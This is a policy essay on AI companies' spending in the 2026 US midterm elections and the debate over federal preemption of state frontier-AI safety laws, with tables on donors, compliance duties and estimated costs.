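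### Who may give and what they must disclose

A super PAC can take unlimited sums from individuals, corporations, unions and other committees, but it must name its donors in federal filings. A "social welfare" nonprofit, often called a 501(c)(4) after its section of the tax code, does not have to name its donors. It can give money to a super PAC, which then names only the nonprofit in its filings, an arrangement critics call dark money.

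Federal contractors may not spend money on elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that Perplexity, an AI company with government contracts, gave $100,000 to Leading the Future through a technically separate entity, Perplex AI.

Both networks divide their campaigning by party. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) traced $20 million from Leading the Future to Think Big, a super PAC aimed at Democratic voters, and another $20 million to American Mission, aimed at Republicans. Think Big's ad praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA," while American Mission's ad called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior." The super PACs that Public First Action funds also changed their tone on President Trump to suit their audience. None of these ads mentioned AI.

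The best defense of industry lobbying is that lawmakers need to hear about a bill's flaws. That defense doesn't cover such ads, because voters and legislators learn nothing about AI legislation from an ad about MAGA, whichever network pays for it.

### How spending on one race can warn other legislators

Leading the Future follows the example of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Fairshake builds a huge reserve of money, uses it to punish candidates who favor regulation the industry doesn't want, and supports friendly candidates in both parties. In 2024 Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, according to Fortune (2025). Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, has also been Fairshake's spokesman. After the 2024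 elections, Congress passed a major cryptocurrency bill.

Campaign spending against one legislator can have more effect as a warning to others than it has on that legislator's race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network spends $8 million against the sponsor of one bill while 50 other legislators are considering similar bills. If each of them sees a one-in-ten chance of being the next target, each faces an expected $800,000 in hostile advertising. The total across all 50 is $40 million, five times what the network has spent. The threat weakens if legislators expect a rival network to defend them, or if they stop believing that the money decides elections.

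By that second measure, 2026 went badly for this kind of spending. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A group can raise its win rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, who lost South Carolina's Senate election. White argues that much of the crypto committees' leverage came from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, and that this dominance has shrunk.

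### Company money and personal money

The main donors gave in different capacities, which affects what their gifts show about a company's position.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Four super PACs | $65 million, of which $25 million came back | Company's |
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | Leading the Future | $50 million | Firm's |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, its founders | Leading the Future | $25 million each | Personal |
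| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Leading the Future | $25 million | Personal |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million, not for elections | Company's |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Public First's super PAC network | $1 million | Personal |

The gifts to Leading the Future in the table total $125 million, the amount Koltai found from these donors in federal filings. The network finished the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank.

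Meta's spending is the easiest to attribute because the company paid for it directly. Meta gave $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million to a California group, and both later returned part of the money. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the refunds came in July and August. A Meta spokesperson called them "adjustments" and would not explain further. Meta's committees backed candidates of both parties, particularly in states that were considering AI legislation or moratoriums on data centers.

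**OpenAI.** The Brockmans gave only half of the $50 million that Leading the Future had announced. In June, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Some employees had criticized the first gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, credits staff pressure for the reversal.

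OpenAI says that it neither directs Leading the Future nor has visibility into its operations, but Transformer reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among the people who advised on creating the network. According to a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*, the company's rule that employees who donate speak only for themselves also covers political advice. That rule is reasonable for most employees, but it is harder to apply to the executive in charge of the company's political work, since outsiders cannot easily tell when he is acting on his own behalf.

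However, OpenAI's position is not the same as the network's. The company endorsed the California, New York and Illinois laws in June 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Public First Action said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. In July Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million, which would bring the group's total, by its own count, to at least $100 million. The company says neither gift may be used to influence the election of any candidate.

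The restriction keeps Anthropic's gift from being spent on campaign ads, but the gift may still help pay for them indirectly. Suppose Public First Action had planned to spend $30 million of its unrestricted money on public education. If Anthropic's gift covers that work, the group can move the $30 million to elections. If it had planned no educational work, the gift doesn't free up any money for elections. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth without seeing the group's budget.

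### The race against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had worked at the data company Palantir, wrote the RAISE Act and sponsored it in the Assembly. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, the Manhattan seat of Representative Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary. Stan estimates that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's analysis of federal records puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, which implies about $13 million from Public First. On either figure, Public First spent at least one and a half times as much as Leading the Future.

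Bores finished second in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result does not suggest that voters in the district rejected AI regulation. It also does not show that the attacks caused Bores's loss, because nobody knows how he would have done if neither network had spent money on the race. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of ..."

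Other legislators could see from the race that sponsoring a strong AI bill might bring $8 million in hostile advertising and more than that in support. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First Action, has promised that "no elected official will stand alone" after backing safeguards. A state legislator with little money and no national profile may doubt that either network would notice, or may decide that it is safest to leave AI alone.

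After the primary, Vlasto denied that his network, Leading the Future, opposed state laws, and he cited its support for the RAISE Act, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). CNBC explains that the network had opposed Bores largely because he pushed for a stronger version of the act, and that it began supporting the law after Governor Hochul won changes that weakened it.

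A group can consistently accept a duty to disclose safety practices and reject the original bill's ban on releasing dangerous models. But Hochul had signed the final amendment in March, three months before the primary, so defeating Bores could no longer change the New York law. The attack on him makes more sense as an effort to keep him from writing laws in Congress, or to warn others who might.

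Colin McGlynn, an AI policy adviser at the progressive group Demand Progress, says Leading the Future claims to want a national framework but opposes "every particular proposal." He made the remark to Cooper, a senior editor at The American Prospect. RAISE is a counterexample, though a fairly weak one, because supporting a law is easy once its opponents have obtained the changes they wanted. The next Congress will be a better test, because the network will have to say which binding federal duties it accepts before they pass.

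### Advertising against RAISE

The American Innovators Network also campaigned against the RAISE Act while it was before the governor. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that the group, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, had spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in New York in 2025. Its contracts with lobbying firms totaled more than $250,000. One of them offered "hyperlocal activation services," which included recruiting local people to speak up and organizing online petitions.

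The group also spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against RAISE and other New York bills. Google showed the group's ads about RAISE more than 6 million times for almost $60,000, or about a cent per view. A campaign against a state bill can therefore reach many people for much less than a congressional race costs.

Some of the group's Facebook ads portrayed the bill as bad for startups and offered readers a form letter to send to the governor. At the time, RAISE covered only companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train models. A startup that builds products on someone else's model might have suffered indirectly, for example if the developer raised its prices. But a reader could easily have signed the letter believing that the bill regulated small companies.

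Bores says he gave the leading AI companies drafts of the bill before he introduced it, and that some gave useful, detailed feedback. He also says California venture capital groups declined an early chance to suggest changes and later spent heavily to kill the bill. The American Innovators Network did not respond to Transformer's requests for comment.

### Paid influencers

WIRED reported in 2026 that Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, was behind a campaign that paid social media influencers to promote American AI and present Chinese AI as a threat. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarizes the findings. Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, said in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) that the influencers had not disclosed the ads and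 that the campaign's vendors had sought out "left-of-center" creators. Both accounts rely on WIRED's reporting and do not independently confirm it.

Federal rules don't require influencers to disclose payment for political endorsements, and neither do most states, according to an August report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Undisclosed posts may therefore be legal, but they leave viewers unable to tell a creator's own opinion from a paid message.

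Groups that favor AI safety pay creators too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The institute describes the program on its website, but individual videos may not tell viewers who paid for them. The same disclosure standard should apply to both campaigns.

### Openness about donors

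Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, but it discloses less about its donors than its opponent, Leading the Future, which names everyone who gives to its super PAC. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) that keeps its donors' names private, although Anthropic has announced its own gifts.

Early in the campaign, Transformer calculated that at least $5.5 million had passed from unnamed donors through Public First Action to its super PACs. The nonprofit's transfers to its three super PACs have since grown to $24.3 million, according to the filings that Koltai examined. If the group respected Anthropic's restriction, none of this money is the company's, and it must have come from donors whom the nonprofit does not have to identify.

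Public First Action declined to discuss its donors with Transformer. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher, appears in the filings because he gave $500,000 directly to one of the group's super PACs. He said the arrangement "seems pretty standard" and that he wanted to counteract the industry's spending. Carson told CNBC that the group's supporters include employees of OpenAI and Google. Some of them might reasonably fear for their careers if their names came out, though the group has not given this as its reason for declining to discuss its donors.

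Transformer also points out that disclosure by AI developers helps the public judge whether a model is dangerous, while disclosure by campaigns helps voters see who is trying to influence them. A person can consistently care more about the first. But a group that asks companies to accept embarrassment and expense for the sake of openness is poorly placed to refuse the same burden on the grounds that its rivals are rich. Public First Action would have had good grounds to object if a frontier developer had hidden its election spending behind a nonprofit.

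Leading the Future's openness also has limits. Build American AI, which it funds, does not have to name its other donors. On the available evidence, Leading the Future is also less open about where its election money goes than about where it comes from. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's investigation, the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this practice violates federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

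### What voters think of AI rules

When it announced its first donation, Anthropic (2026) cited a poll in which 69 percent of Americans said the government was "not doing enough to regulate the use of AI." The wording is broad enough that someone worried about deepfakes, job losses or children's chatbots could agree with it without having any view on safety frameworks or incident reports. It also leaves out costs, and support for regulation in general often falls when a question includes them.

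Supporters of RAISE cited a poll in which 84 percent of New Yorkers backed the bill. Transformer reports the figure without the wording of the question, so readers cannot tell how the pollster described the bill or whether it presented the arguments against it. Cooper cites two other polls that measure attitudes toward the industry rather than toward regulating it. NBC News found that 56 percent of people viewed AI negatively, and Heatmap News found that Americans opposed data centers by 71 to 21 percent.

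Data centers also dominated the election. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and Graham's opponent in South Carolina called her "Data Center Darline." Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win control of Congress. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026), which openly celebrates the Democratic campaigns, counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with ads about holding technology companies accountable. Most of these ads concerned the cost of living or corruption, but one in North Carolina attacked a Republican for accepting an AI super PAC's support. Legislators who once feared that the industry would spend against them may now also have reason to fear its support.

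## The objection that states should not set the rules

Leading the Future says it wants a single national standard, and most of the large developers want Congress to eventually set the rules instead of the states. The case for this is serious, regardless of who pays to promote it.

A developer trains a frontier model once and usually releases it nationwide on the same day, so it can't easily build one version for New York and another for Texas. If 50 legislatures each write their own definitions, forms and deadlines, the developer has to follow all of them, and its safety staff lose time to paperwork that doesn't improve safety. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future told TechCrunch that a patchwork of state laws would "slow us in the race against China," according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*.

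The risks are also largely matters of national security. Unlike states, federal agencies have classified intelligence about weapons programs and foreign hackers. CSIS reports that by mid-2026 CAISI, the federal testing center, had agreements to evaluate five developers' models before release. In June the federal government also used export controls, a power states don't have, to block people who are not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

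Finally, one large state can in effect legislate for the whole country. No major developer will give up the California market, so California's rules also govern products used in Texas, where nobody voted for the legislators who wrote them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that California, New York and Illinois have together created "a de facto national compliance standard," and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reaches the same conclusion.

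The first and last of these complaints are in tension. If three states have set a national standard, developers have one template to follow, and the patchwork burdens them only to the extent that state rules still differ.

### What the differences cost in paperwork

The table shows what a large developer would have to prepare once all three laws are fully in force in 2028.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | What one developer prepares |
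|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Describes its approach | Describes "in detail" how it handles each subject | Describes its approach | One document, written to New York's standard |
| Report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with machine-readable summaries | One report in a machine-readable format |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Quarterly | Quarterly | Quarterly | One text, sent to three states |
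| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | One text, sent within 72 hours |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year | Two statements |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year | One audit report with a public summary |

Suppose the developer releases two models in a year, assesses its internal use every quarter and has no incidents. California alone would require seven documents: an updated framework, two model reports and four quarterly summaries. New York and Illinois would add the audit report, the Illinois registration and, every second year, the New York registration, for a total of nine or ten. The developer would also send each quarterly summary to three states instead of one, which makes 12 submissions instead of four.

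The other two states' laws also add five deadlines to California's: 72 hours to report incidents, two dates for renewing registration, an annual audit, and 30 days to publish the audit's results. All three states share the 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger.

This is a small burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. None of the three laws forbids anything that another requires, so a developer can comply with all of them by following the strictest version of each duty. Apart from the audit, Latham & Watkins expects Illinois to require "only modest adjustments" to developers' existing compliance programs. Law firms earn money from complicated compliance, so they have little reason to understate the work. The audit is the largest added burden, but a uniform federal law that required audits would impose the same cost.

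The objection is stronger as a forecast. If all 50 states adopted the template, the developer would send 200 quarterly summaries a year, and after an incident it would have three days to notify at least 50 offices. Future laws may also depart from the template. A Michigan bill that CSIS describes would cover developers that spent more than $5 million on computing power for a model and $100 million on all their models within a year, whatever their revenue. However, most of the hundreds of AI bills that states have introduced have little to do with frontier models, so a company that cites the total while opposing a frontier transparency bill is exaggerating the problem.

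The states have also offered a partial solution by letting a federal standard replace their own. New York's clause covers only incident reporting, and the state would still get a copy of each report under the New York State Senate's final text. In Illinois, a qualifying federal standard could replace the whole act. The federal government could therefore cut much of the duplication without overriding any state law, but it would first have to write a standard that qualifies.

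**National security.** This part of the objection is strongest against state officials testing models or blocking releases, which none of the three laws requires. It also has some force against disclosure, because at least three state offices will hold confidential summaries of what a dangerous model can do, and each office is another target for hackers. New York and Illinois both require officials to restrict access to these reports, and developers could reasonably ask for stronger protection. The risk of hacking is a reason to improve security or send the reports to a single federal recipient, but a weak reason to have no reports.

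**One state governing the rest.** The Supreme Court has allowed state laws to have considerable effects in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, although most of the affected farms were in other states. Voters elsewhere can still turn to Congress, which can override a state law.

### How preemption works

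The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Congress can say in a statute which state laws it overrides, and courts can also find that a state law conflicts with a federal one. A federal law can be a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states may require employers to pay more. A ceiling stops states from going further. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* compares the choice between the two to the long and still unresolved fight over a national privacy law.

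A ceiling can replace state laws with a federal standard, or it can bar them and put nothing in their place, which is usually called a moratorium. How much the two differ in practice depends on how much the federal standard requires. The AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* warns of a standard so weak that it would "effectively function as a moratorium." That would be the result if Congress asked each developer for one page about safety and barred the states from asking for more.

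### The moratorium of 2025 and the orders that followed

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into a budget bill that could pass the Senate by a simple majority. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models and automated decision systems, but it exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy. It set no federal safety standard for developers in return.

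Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the push for the moratorium in the Senate. In June 2025, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to pass it. Opponents included Anthropic, 40 state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year compromise with Cruz, then abandoned it and helped lead the effort to remove the provision. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

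Senators opposed preemption less strongly than the vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to strike the moratorium once it was clearly going to fail, and a year later he was negotiating another bill to override state laws. Whittaker's *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead* explains that Republicans remained split because conservative states were writing their own technology rules and governors were defending them against the White House. Late in 2025, supporters of preemption threatened to add a limit on state AI laws to the annual defense bill, according to the AI Now Institute's *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI*, but that attempt also failed.

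The White House then acted without Congress. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already recommended limiting some federal AI funding to states with burdensome rules. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones," as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The order set up an AI litigation task force to challenge state laws and outlined further funding limits.

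An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a judge that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. A conflict is harder to show because Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI, and the Supreme Court's decision in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross makes it harder to argue that California is regulating other states.

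In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a light national framework that would override existing and future state AI laws. Its June 2026 order on frontier models created only a voluntary review. The administration therefore worked against state requirements for a year after the moratorium failed, without proposing comparable federal ones.

### The bills before Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. In July they introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The table compares their proposals with the 2025 moratorium and the Senate talks that became public in September.

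| Proposal | What states could no longer regulate | What developers would owe instead | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Most uses and models of AI | Nothing | Ten years, then five in the compromise |
| Great American AI Act draft | The development of AI models | Frameworks, model reports, incident reports, outside verification every six months | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Similar duties, plus federal emergency orders | No end date in the sponsors' summary |
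| Senate talks | Not yet public | Duty of care, with federal power to block a release | Not yet public |

The June draft would have suspended only state laws that specifically regulated model development. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that many state laws don't separate development from use. A law about chatbots, for example, might require a company to change how it trains a model. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful overall because it would have overridden so much state law.

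The FRONTIER Act would be stricter than the state laws in several ways, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. A theft of model weights or a loss of control would count as a critical safety incident, and the summary mentions no requirement that anyone be hurt. Under that wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack.

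The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside body to continuously assess whether their safeguards were adequate. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

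In exchange, states could impose no "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas the bill covers. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill would override laws already in force, but the summary names SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois act as targets. The bill would preserve generally applicable laws, which probably include the consumer and nuisance laws that California is using to sue OpenAI.

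Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The preemption would also stop states from improving on the federal law. Illinois added mandatory audits less than ten months after California enacted SB 53. It could not have added them if the FRONTIER Act had already been in force without an audit requirement.

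In the Senate, Cruz was negotiating with Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Under the terms Stan relayed from Reuters, a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and by mid-September they had published no text.

By early December none of these proposals had become law, and any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January will have to start again. A bill outside the budget process also needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. In 2026 this meant winning over seven Democrats, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*. Democrats will control both houses from January, but they will still need Republican votes and, in practice, the president's signature. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of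 state laws to outlast the midterms, although the elections could lead to a federal standard.

### Positions between state control and preemption

In June 2025, while the moratorium was before the Senate, Amodei called it too blunt in a New York Times op-ed. He proposed a federal standard that would make frontier developers publish how they test for and reduce severe risks. In the meantime, states could pass narrow transparency laws, which the federal standard could later supersede.

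Anthropic's 2026 condition is more demanding. A federal law would have to be at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals and override state laws only on the functions it covers. The FRONTIER Act roughly meets the second requirement. It seems to fall short of the first, since it applies from 10^26 operations instead of 10^25 and its summary doesn't mention a public risk report every six months. Such a condition protects against a weak federal law, but it also uses one company's proposals to decide what counts as weak.

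OpenAI's "reverse federalism," in which state laws lead up to a national one, has partly happened already, because the House proposals took much of their structure from the California, New York and Illinois laws. But states can copy each other's mistakes, as New York and Illinois did with California's narrow definition of a reportable incident. When state laws match, legislators also have less chance to compare approaches, and CSIS considers such comparison one of the main benefits of letting states experiment.

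Congress could also set one standard and let many officials enforce it. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) described the June draft this way and compared it to the Clean Air Act. Under that draft, state attorneys general could choose to receive developers' confidential reports and sue over violations, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure." The FRONTIER Act keeps this feature. Developers would have uniform duties, and state attorneys general could still enforce them if a federal administration lost interest in doing so.

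### When "we prefer a federal rule" is a real alternative

A company that prefers a federal rule doesn't have to oppose state laws while it waits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state law would prevent 10 units of harm over some period, that a federal law would prevent 15, and that Congress has a 20 percent chance of passing one in time. Blocking the state law and waiting for Congress would then prevent 3 units of harm on average, fewer than the state law alone.

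| Policy | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|
| Block the state law and wait for Congress | 0.2 × 15 = 3 |
| Pass the state law and never replace it | 10 |
| Pass the state law and replace it if Congress acts | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 11 |

Waiting without a state law is better than having only the state law if the chance of federal action is above two-thirds (10 ÷ 15). But passing the state law and replacing it if Congress acts is better than waiting whenever federal action is uncertain, unless the state law makes Congress less likely to act. So far, state laws seem to have made Congress more likely to act, because they gave it a template and gave developers a reason to want a national rule.

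This calculation leaves out compliance costs, which could reverse the result for a very burdensome state law. The differences among the three current laws are far too small to reverse it.

Outsiders can't observe whether a company's preference for federal rules is sincere, but they can check three kinds of conduct:

- **Did it publish a federal text?** A bill or a detailed list of duties commits a company much more than a statement in favor of "a national framework."
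- **Did it lobby for that text?** Lobbying reports don't show this, so the company would have to publish its letters or its comments on specific bills.
- **Did it accept state law in the meantime?** A company can ask for changes to a state bill and still pass this test if it names a version it would support.

The public record gives fairly clear answers to the first and third questions.

| | Most detailed federal proposal | Conduct toward state laws |
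|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Detailed framework in 2026, and a draft bill that leaked | Sought to narrow SB 1047 and criticized the early RAISE Act, then backed all three current laws |
| OpenAI | Policy blueprint in 2026 | Opposed SB 1047, sought an exemption in 2025, endorsed all three laws in 2026 |
| Google | White paper on an industry-funded regulator in 2026 | Opposed SB 1047 unless amended, and says it has supported state disclosure laws |
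| Microsoft | Licensing blueprint in 2023 | Criticizes the patchwork |
| Meta | Essay on cooperation with the government in 2026 | Raised concerns about SB 1047 and funded candidates in states considering AI laws |
| Leading the Future | General support for a national framework | Opposed a stronger RAISE Act, then supported the weakened one |

Anthropic does best on these tests, although it published its detailed proposals only in 2026. OpenAI would have failed the third test in 2024 but passes it now. If the Financial Times report was accurate, lobbyists for Google, Microsoft and Meta asked Congress to block state laws in 2025, when the bill offered no federal safety standard to replace them. Microsoft had published its licensing plan two years earlier, but the moratorium would have taken effect even if Congress never adopted such a plan.

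The second test has been easier to apply since July 2026, because a developer that wants a national standard can now respond to a specific bill, the FRONTIER Act. It can say whether it would accept the bill, which clauses it would change, and whether state laws should stay in force until the federal duties begin. The last point matters because the bill gives officials 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and they could miss that deadline. If preemption began as soon as the president signed the bill, developers could have weaker duties than they have now until the requirements were written.

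## The objections from cost, delay and market power

A single federal law could end the complaints about differing state rules, but developers could still object that transparency rules cost too much, slow American companies while Chinese rivals keep going, or shield the largest companies from competition. All three objections are much stronger against audits and blocking powers than against a duty to publish.

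### What compliance costs

A frontier developer can afford lawyers, so the more serious burden may be on its experts' time. The people best able to summarize a risk assessment are often those who ran the tests, and while they work on a filing they aren't looking for dangers. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, made a related point about New York's RAISE Act in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025). He warned that the bill could put compliance ahead of "actual safety outcomes." He asked, for example, why the bill should also hold a model that had passed an independent audit to a separate standard of reasonableness.

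Rinehart produced one of the few published cost estimates for frontier laws. He used several leading language models to estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with the June 2025 version of the bill. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year.

The dollar cost depends on the hourly rate of whoever does the work. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* quotes an official estimate for privacy risk assessments that used a blended wage of $56.40 an hour, and $100.61 for lawyers. AI companies pay much more. Karpf mentions Anthropic job advertisements that offer entry-level staff about $400,000 a year, or roughly $200 an hour. The last row uses an invented rate for outside lawyers.

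| Cost per hour | 1,070 hours | 2,810 hours | Higher figure as a share of $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $56.40 | $60,000 | $158,000 | 0.03% |
| $100.61 | $108,000 | $283,000 | 0.06% |
| $200 | $214,000 | $562,000 | 0.11% |
| $1,000 (invented) | $1.07 million | $2.81 million | 0.56% |

These figures are guesses by language models, and nobody has checked them against a company's actual spending. Rinehart thinks their wide range shows that the law's burden is unpredictable, but it may only reflect how little information the models had. He also used an early version of the bill, which, unlike the final law, required regular audits and banned unreasonably risky models.

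Even so, the estimate gives a rough sense of scale. Its highest figure, 2,810 hours, is about a year and a half of one person's work, which could strain a safety team of five but is little for a company with thousands of employees.

Cost estimates for the EU's AI Act are much higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might sidestep the act, cites estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems and as much as 17 percent of development costs. According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the 17 percent figure comes from a study that the European Commission ordered before publishing its draft. The Commission itself estimated the added cost at 6 to 10 percent.

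Both percentages are estimates for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, not for general-purpose models or the Code of Practice. Applying them to frontier models gives strange results. Training a frontier model cost around $100 million in 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on approval rules for such models. Seventeen percent of that is $17 million, roughly 40 times the €400,000 estimate. Seventeen percent equals €400,000 only for a system that costs about €2.4 million to develop. Most of a frontier model's cost is computing, and using more of it does not make a safety report take longer to write.

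### Fixed costs and the revenue exemption

A fixed cost takes a larger share of revenue from small companies than from large ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a transparency rule cost every developer $2 million a year. That would be 0.4 percent of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold, but 20 percent for a company earning $10 million. The smaller company might have to hire several fewer engineers.

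SB 53 avoids most of this problem. A company with $10 million in revenue usually doesn't train models above the computing threshold, and one that does only has to produce basic reports, as Clifford Chance's *SB 53 California Sets Standards for AI Transparency* (2025) and National Law Review explain.

In the next table, those basic reports cost $50,000 a year, full disclosure costs $2 million, and an annual audit adds $3 million. All three figures are invented. Every company in the table trains a model above the computing threshold.

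| Annual revenue | Disclosure, no exemption | Disclosure, with exemption | Disclosure and audit, with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| $499 million | 0.4% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| $501 million | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1% |
| $3 billion | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.17% |

When a company crosses the exemption's $500 million threshold, its annual cost rises from $50,000 to $2 million, or to $5 million with an audit. With a 10 percent profit margin, it would need almost $20 million in extra revenue to cover the increase, or almost $50 million with an audit. Companies near the threshold could therefore have a reason to stay just below it. Phasing the duties in would reduce that incentive.

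The exemption also weakens safety, since a well-funded startup with few sales could train a dangerous model without publishing a safety framework.

The added cost for the largest developers is probably less than $2 million, because they already publish system cards. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that these cards can satisfy part of the act.

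Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, notes that some startups dispute that revenue exemptions spare them. He urges legislators to look at what companies experience rather than at a bill's text. Costs could reach an exempt company indirectly. A bank might ask every AI supplier for documents that the law requires only from large ones, or a big developer might buy the startup and bring it under the law. Evidence that this happens often would strengthen the cost objection, but Frazier gives no figures.

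Audits are a more serious expense, and in financial auditing the burden has fallen hardest on small companies. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules for public companies, the US Government Accountability Office found that the smallest ones paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with $0.13 for the largest. Congress later permanently exempted small companies from one of the most expensive requirements, an outside audit of their internal controls. Illinois exempts smaller AI developers from the start, but few qualified auditors are available, so fees could be high for companies just above the threshold.

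### Delay and the race with China

In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg makes the fullest case against delay, warning against slowing American releases by even a month. He argues that competitors copy new ideas within months, so even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable." He expects the countries that lead to shape the balance of power, and thinks falling behind would almost certainly do more lasting damage to national security than any specific problem in AI's development. If he is right, a rule that prevents a small harm at home could cause a larger one by letting China take the lead.

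This is a serious argument against rules that hold back a model, but many rules don't.

| Rule | Delay it causes |
|---|---|
| Safety framework and model report | None, if the company writes them while it tests the model |
| Incident report | None, because the report follows the incident |
| Annual audit, as in Illinois | None, because no release has to wait for it |
| Review before release | As long as the review takes |
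| Emergency order under the proposed FRONTIER Act | Up to 45 days, then up to 90 more |
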